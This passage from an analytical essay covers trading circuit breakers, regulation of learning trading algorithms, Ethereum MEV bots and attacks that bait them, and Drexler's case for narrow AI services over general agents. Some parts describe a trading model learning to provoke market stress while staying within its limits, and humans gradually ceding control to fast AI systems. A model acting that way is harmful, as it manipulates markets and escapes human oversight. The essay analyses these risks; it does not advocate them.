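Halts are meant to give buyers time to arrive, but they can also encourage people to sell. Suppose the market has fallen 6% and will halt at 7%. A fund that must raise cash today can sell now, or wait and risk finding the market closed. If many funds sell now, they cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, shows that it can arise even when all investors behave rationally, because borrowers know they won't be able to reduce their positions during the halt.

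In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in its CSI 300 share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. On January 7, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and its loss reached 7% a couple of minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night. The rule probably wasn't the only cause of the fall, because investors were also worried about China's currency, but with thresholds this close together, sellers had good reason to hurry before the market closed.

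Evidence from other markets is mixed on whether price limits pull prices toward them. A study of Taiwan's exchange found that prices accelerated as they neared the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower one. In Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found that prices tended to reverse before they got there. US markets hit the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended. Its members run exchanges or trade on them, so they had a stake in the conclusion. Together, the cases suggest that a limit pulls prices less strongly when it triggers a short halt with an orderly restart than when it threatens to end trading for the day.

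Halting shares one at a time can make the funds that hold them hard to value. During the wave of US halts in August 2015, arbitrageurs couldn't work out what these funds were worth, and some of the funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

### Supervising a system that learns

Caps also work on a learning system, as long as it can't change them, but approval before launch is less useful if the system keeps changing afterwards. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that small recalibrations could add up to a large untested change. For example, if monthly retraining raised a program's average order size by 3% each time, the average would double in two years.

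Neither RTS 6 nor the EU law it supplements specifically addresses AI, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently treat AI trading as high-risk. ESMA still expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm using an end-to-end learner would find that difficult. The FCA said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a model might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also worried that firms using similar models would take similar positions and then sell together.

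Order checks are poorly suited to both problems, because both can occur while every order and every firm stays within its limits. RTS 6 requires separate surveillance software to look for manipulation, but the software's alerts may come as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if people are involved in producing them. A program that had learned to manipulate the market could do so many times before anyone saw an alert.

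### What the checks cost

Simple checks take only a few nanoseconds on a fast chip, a delay that would seldom have changed who won the races between traders in London. Checks in ordinary software can take microseconds, which would matter much more.

Limits that cover a whole firm are harder to enforce quickly. If programs in Chicago and New York share a cap of 2,000 shares, each has to check the other's position before trading, and a round trip by microwave takes about 8 milliseconds. The firm can instead give each program its own cap of 1,000 so that neither has to wait, but then one may have to stop at 1,000 shares while the other holds none.

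A high-frequency firm's earnings depend on its speed relative to its rivals, so a check that delays everyone equally barely reduces its earnings, while skipping the check might move it ahead. The Chicago Fed's interviews suggest that many firms skipped checks for this reason. All ten firms in the FCA's 2025 sample had adequate checks and were still in business, but the law requires the same checks of their UK rivals. The sample therefore shows that firms can compete under common limits, but not whether they would keep those limits if the law let rivals drop them.

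Limits also stop legitimate trades, and firms may loosen them for that reason alone. Citigroup's algorithm suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the morning of the mistaken basket, the algorithm suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days later.

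## How far does the evidence from markets carry to other contests between AI systems?

Citigroup could restore its old threshold four days after the mistaken basket order because the bank, the exchanges and the rules were still in place. In most other contests, mistakes are harder to recover from. Bounded programs have done well in trading partly because of how markets work, so their success is good evidence about cyber conflict, war or business only where those contests work in similar ways.

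### Six features that help narrow programs

A trading program can only place, change or cancel an order, so its designers can write a rule for each action, and one set of risk checks can cover them all. With three possible actions at each step, ten steps allow 59,049 sequences, which a computer can search in full, but with 1,000 commands at each step they allow 10³⁰, and designers could prepare for only a tiny fraction of those.

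Trading results are also measured in money, so a firm can compare any two strategies in the same unit, move capital from the worse to the better, and close any that loses too much. The firm's programs don't need goals beyond their own trades for this to work.

Fast strategies produce results so quickly that, by the Sharpe-ratio arithmetic, about two weeks can be enough to show that a very good one works. A program that has stopped working also soon shows losses. People can therefore correct a narrow program often enough that it doesn't have to adapt by itself.

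In trading, capital limits the damage from a failure. Knight's shareholders lost most of their company, but they couldn't lose more than they had invested, and the rest of the market kept trading. An industry like this can learn what works by letting many firms try and some fail.

An exchange acts as a referee. It decides whose order came first, cancels some trades at absurd prices and can halt the market, as CME's software did for five seconds in 2010. A program doesn't have to cope with every emergency if a halt gives people time to step in.

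Finally, the law forbids rivals from attacking one another's machines. A competitor can be faster than our market maker, but it can't lawfully break into the firm's servers and raise the 2,000-share cap. Spoofing, the closest thing to an attack, is also illegal. The firm can therefore leave security to other staff and build a program that only trades.

| Feature of trading | Cyber conflict | War | Business strategy |
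|---|---|---|---|
| Few kinds of action | No, attackers invent new ones | Only for single weapons or defences | No |
| Score in money | Sometimes, for criminals | No | Yes |
| Quick feedback | Often for attackers, less so for defenders | In a skirmish, but not in a whole war | Seldom |
| Capped losses | For many attackers, but not for defenders | No | Mostly, for shareholders |
| Referee that can halt play | No | No | Courts and regulators, slowly |
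| Machines safe from rivals | No | No | By law |

### Cyber conflict, war and business

Cyber conflict differs from trading in nearly every row of the table. A program that recognises known attacks is as narrow as one that quotes prices, but a newly discovered software flaw allows an attack that the program's designers couldn't have listed. The attacker can also practise on a copy of the program until an attack gets past it. Once inside the network, the attacker may be able to switch off the limits on the program.

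A system that finds its own methods should therefore have a bigger advantage here than in trading. Language-model agents already exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. But Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVAGE* that such agents work inside well-defined sandboxes. These sandboxes share several features with trading, such as clear rules and quick scoring, so success in them is weaker evidence about an open conflict with a live opponent.

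Even in an open conflict, defenders can split much of the work into narrow tasks, such as scanning code, testing repairs or disconnecting an infected machine. An AI system can also invent new methods of attack without choosing whom to attack. A cyber agent might need a long list of actions (the third of the five questions from the first section) while people keep its goal narrow.

In war, how well the comparison with markets holds depends on the level of decision. A missile-defence system has one task, few actions and only seconds to act, and Drexler counts it, like high-frequency trading, as tactical. A whole campaign is different because commanders can't replay it to see whether another plan would have worked, and people on the same side may disagree about how many lives a town or an alliance is worth.

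These conditions make it hard to tune a narrow program to run a campaign, and just as hard to train or test an autonomous agent for the job. Mistakes are also more serious. If delegating the decision to launch weapons carried a 1% chance each year of an unrecoverable error, the chance over 20 years would be about 18%. A trading industry can survive if its firms fail at that rate, but a country can't recover from its own destruction. Governments might still delegate for fear of a faster enemy, because losing the war could be unrecoverable too.

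Business strategy, like trading, is measured by profit and has much of the same protection from unlimited loss, but a company can also hire, sue, lobby, buy a rival or launch a product. If building a company pays better than trading, as sceptics of trading agents argue, a general agent has the most room to outperform a narrow program in business strategy, and the trading record provides little evidence about it.

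### Did the law keep trading programs narrow?

Trading firms must by law cap their programs' orders and positions, so the caps are poor evidence that capped programs win. The law is a weaker explanation for the programs' narrow goals. European rules require a person to authorise an algorithm before launch, which rules out a system that launches its own strategies, but they don't prevent a program from moving capital among strategies that people have approved, as Renaissance's does. Regulation could still account for some of the narrowness, because a firm that must explain its algorithms to a regulator has a reason to keep them simple.

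Markets on public blockchains offer a partial check. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, one of the largest, people can swap tokens through a decentralized exchange, where a smart contract holds the tokens and sets the price. Transactions often wait in public before they enter a block, and whoever assembles the block can choose their order. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues named the profit available from this choice "miner extractable value", now called "maximal extractable value" (MEV).

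### Sandwiches and fee auctions

One way to collect MEV is a sandwich attack, in which a bot buys just before somebody else's purchase and sells just after it. On a simple decentralized exchange that holds x ether and y tokens, a buyer who pays in q ether receives

tokens received = y · q / (x + q)

if there are no fees. Suppose the exchange holds 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 tokens, and a user wants to spend 50 ether.

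1. A bot sees the waiting purchase, spends 50 ether first and gets about 47,619 tokens.
2. The user's 50 ether now buys only 43,290 tokens, about 9% fewer than without the bot.
3. The bot sells its tokens for about 54.75 ether, a profit of 4.75 before fees.

The user can set a minimum number of tokens to accept, which limits how much the bot can take. Trading ahead of a customer's order in this way is often illegal in regulated markets, but bots do it openly on Ethereum.

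A bot can also buy a token on one exchange and sell it on another inside a single transaction, and cancel the whole transaction if either trade fails. Unlike the firm in the New York and Chicago example, the bot can't be left with half the trade, so the technology itself limits the loss. Daian and colleagues counted at least $6 million of revenue from trades like these by early 2019.

Bots compete for a place in the block by offering higher fees. In one race that Daian and colleagues recorded, a bot offered a fee rate of 25.10. About 1.6 seconds later a rival offered 25.00 and almost immediately raised its offer to 28.75, and the first bot responded with 28.81 about 55 milliseconds later. Such bidding can use up the profit the bots are competing for, much as spending on faster connections does in stock trading. According to *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026),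 when many bots find the same opportunity, most of its value goes to the validator, the operator whose turn it is to add the block.

### How narrow are the blockchain bots?

Most MEV bots do one job. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) lists arbitrage, sandwiching and liquidation as the three most common MEV strategies. A liquidation bot, for example, repays a loan at risk of default and takes the borrower's collateral at a discount. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* reports that operators specialise in particular strategies and that, in some kinds of arbitrage, a few of them account for most of the volume.

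*No Place to Hide* (2026) followed seven Ethereum bots that sandwich trades that traders had tried to keep out of public view. The two busiest made 78% of the 30,607 attacks. The bots hardly overlapped, and each took over from the last within a week. Similarities in their code and deployment history indicate that a single owner ran all seven, replacing the bots over time as an ordinary trading firm would.

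The environment also selects among narrow designs. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu, 2026) compares two kinds of arbitrage bot on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum. One kind finds an opportunity, then sends a transaction to exploit it. The other sends many transactions that look for an opportunity as they run, and most of them fail. The second kind made up 23% of arbitrage activity but 95% of the spam. Base's later changes to its transaction ordering and minimum fees favoured the first kind. The successful bots did not have broader goals in either case.

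Blockchain trading bots are narrow even where the law doesn't require it, which is fairly good evidence that regulation isn't the main reason successful trading programs are narrow. The bots are weaker evidence about whether firms would keep their caps voluntarily, because bundled transactions already protect them from many losses. They are also as short of time as high-frequency programs, so the need for speed may keep them narrow.

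### Baiting the bots

Blockchain markets also lack the protection from rivals that stock traders have, and the bots' fixed behavior has made them targets. In June 2026 an attacker drained about $7.5 million from JaredFromSubway, one of the best-known sandwich bots. According to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*, the attacker created fake tokens and let the bot make small, real profits on them over 97 blocks. In these trades the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its money and never revoked that permission. The attacker then used all the permissions at once. The bot's operator asked for about half the money back and threatened legal action.

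*Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) found 104 attacks that baited such bots, with total losses of about $2.76 million. Its automated tool for finding weak spots in contracts could have prevented about $2.45 million of that, so operators could have avoided most of the losses by checking their narrow programs better, without making them more autonomous. A general agent might notice that an opportunity looked too good, but it could also fall for bait that a simple rule would reject.

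A more elaborate trap cost several bots about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran an Ethereum validator and posted eight transactions as bait. Sandwich bots placed purchases ahead of them. On the validator's turn, a relay, which passes proposed blocks to validators, offered it a block containing the bots' trades. The validator signed an invalid header, and the relay revealed the block's contents without checking the header. The brothers then built their own block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. Their validator paid a penalty of about one ether.

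US prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud. A jury couldn't agree on a verdict in November 2025, and a year later Judge Clarke acquitted them because the government hadn't proved that they made a material false statement. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She didn't rule on whether the scheme was moral or broke other laws, and the brothers spent two and a half years facing criminal charges, so these markets do have legal limits, though few.

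### Have language models replaced the bots?

Published studies don't yet show language-model agents displacing these bots. Wen and colleagues report that experienced teams still dominate. Their own system, EVAGE, uses language models to write the bots but not to trade live, because the models respond too slowly.

One agent in EVAGE coordinates three others, which separately handle the data, the trading plan and the testing. A fixed program replays each finished bot on past blocks, and the agents can't alter the results. The system adapted all 11 strategies it was given, which were written for one kind of exchange, to two other kinds. It also produced five new variants and moved strategies to other blockchains, all for less than $60 in model fees.

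In one case, an existing rule tried a few multiples of a standard trade size, spent about $238,000 after another trader's large swap, and made a profit of 9.8 ether. EVAGE's version searched a wider range, spent about $1.9 million and made 71.3 ether on the same opportunity. But all five variants combined a known strategy with ternary search, a method already in the code, and none added a new sequence of trades. Ternary search tests two trade sizes and discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, which works when profit rises to a single peak and then falls. Where profit levelled off instead, the search sometimes stopped too soon, and one variant earned less than the strategy it was meant to improve.

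The profits are upper bounds, because the replays assume unlimited capital, no rivals and no payments to the people who assemble blocks. In live markets, the 71.3 ether would have attracted other bots. EVAGE is therefore evidence that language models can do some of a bot programmer's work cheaply, but it can't show whether the bots they write would beat rival bots.

Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, call the meeting of AI agents and MEV "unexplored". They model an agent that buys a token on one blockchain and sells it on another, with the size of each trade given by

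trade size = p(μ − p) / (λσ²)

where p is the price now on the first blockchain, μ is the expected price on the second, σ is the uncertainty in that price, and λ is the caution that the developer sets. If p is $3,000, μ is $3,003, σ is $3 and λ is 0.1, the agent trades $10,000. Although Ye and colleagues call it autonomous, its formula makes it about as bounded as the Avellaneda–Stoikov dealer.

The formula also makes the agent predictable. Anyone who works out λ from its past trades can estimate the next one and trade ahead of it. Moving tokens between blockchains takes about 242 seconds on average, and rivals can see the transfer in progress. In simulations, adding some randomness cut the agent's exposure by more than half and reduced its profit modestly. An agent that pursues its goal without accounting for observers can therefore lose to a narrower program that only has to recognise its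 trading pattern.

### What silence about agents can prove

The most successful firms have the best reason to keep quiet. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that some leading firm already profits from an autonomous agent, and a 20% chance each year that word of it would get out. After a year without news, the observer should lower the estimate only to about 26%, and after five years to about 12%. The 20% is a guess. If it were 5%, the estimate after five years without news would still be about 25%.

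Blockchain markets reduce this problem because anyone can read the transactions, even when the bots' code is hidden. Researchers were able to use those transactions to tie seven bots to one owner. But the transactions don't show how the owner writes new bots. If an AI agent redesigned them every night, an outsider would see the same succession of narrow programs as if a person had done it.

The older evidence is limited more by its date than by secrecy, because before capable general agents existed, narrow programs won only against other narrow programs. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more relevant but still thin. Language-model agents have mostly done badly when trading by themselves, and firms use them in research under human review. Wen and colleagues ran EVAGE on only one model, GPT-5.4, and a better model might make better bots.

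Blockchain markets are a good place to watch for autonomous agents starting to beat narrow bots. Entry is cheap, operators can stay anonymous, and no committee has to approve a strategy, so if autonomous agents can win, someone there has the motive and freedom to try them.

### Who chooses the strategy?

As the first section noted, Drexler's account doesn't cover the many decisions that fall between a microsecond quote and a ten-year plan. One argument from online debates holds that better agents will gradually take over these decisions, starting with the shortest-term ones. Suppose a person needs an hour to write an advertisement and a minute to judge one. A machine that thinks 3,600 times faster writes one every second, so a manager can review only one in sixty. To keep up, the manager starts approving whole campaigns instead of single advertisements, then hands over the advertising business,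 and eventually just tells the system to make money.

Drexler would answer that the manager gives up more safety and gains less at each step. If a system's three best plans are worth $100 million, $99 million and $98 million, a manager who keeps control and picks the worst of them loses only 2%. If they are worth $100 million, $60 million and $20 million, a rival that lets its system choose could pull ahead. Drexler's argument works if, as he expects, good systems offer several excellent options.

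He also suggests comparing options on several criteria without reducing them to one score. Suppose plan A earns $10 million with a 5% risk of bankruptcy, plan B earns $8 million with a 1% risk, and plan C earns $7 million with a 2% risk. The system can drop C because B is better on both counts, but choosing between A and B is a value judgment left to a person. The system still controls the list, though. If it considers 1,000 plans and shows three, a person can't choose any of the others. Drexler would have independent systems propose and criticise plans, which helps as long as they don't share blind spots.

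The argument about advertisements is strongest where results come quickly and are measured in money, since an owner can then judge the system by its profits without understanding its choices. Renaissance's allocation of capital meets these conditions, and advertising and pricing might too. In war, the criteria for success conflict and results come too late to show that the machine's choices were better, so a government that handed over its strategy would be acting on faith or fear. Competition will probably push automation further into the middle of a business than Drexler's two categories suggest, while giving much less reason to let machines decide the aims of a war.

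Drexler revisited his report after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He thought his model still fitted well, because developers were adapting general language models to focused roles. EVAGE, whose agents each have one job, is an example. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of focused ones. But he conceded that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that putting many abilities in one model weakens his earlier claim that a general agent would be more complicated than a collection of services.

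That concession affects the trading analogy. The quoting program can't set strategy because it contains only a formula, but the model that writes EVAGE's trading plans could also choose its targets if somebody changed its instructions. The owner of a language model therefore has to keep choosing to limit its role, and a competitor can easily choose otherwise.

Drexler proposes building a referee for contests that lack one. He imagines security services that test their defences in advance against simulated attackers and then limit what any hostile system can physically do. He calls this only a sketch, and it depends on the defenders preparing first and with far more resources than the attackers. A referee can also be hard to get right, as on Ethereum, where the 2023 trap worked by deceiving the relay that was supposed to keep the blocks' contents hidden.
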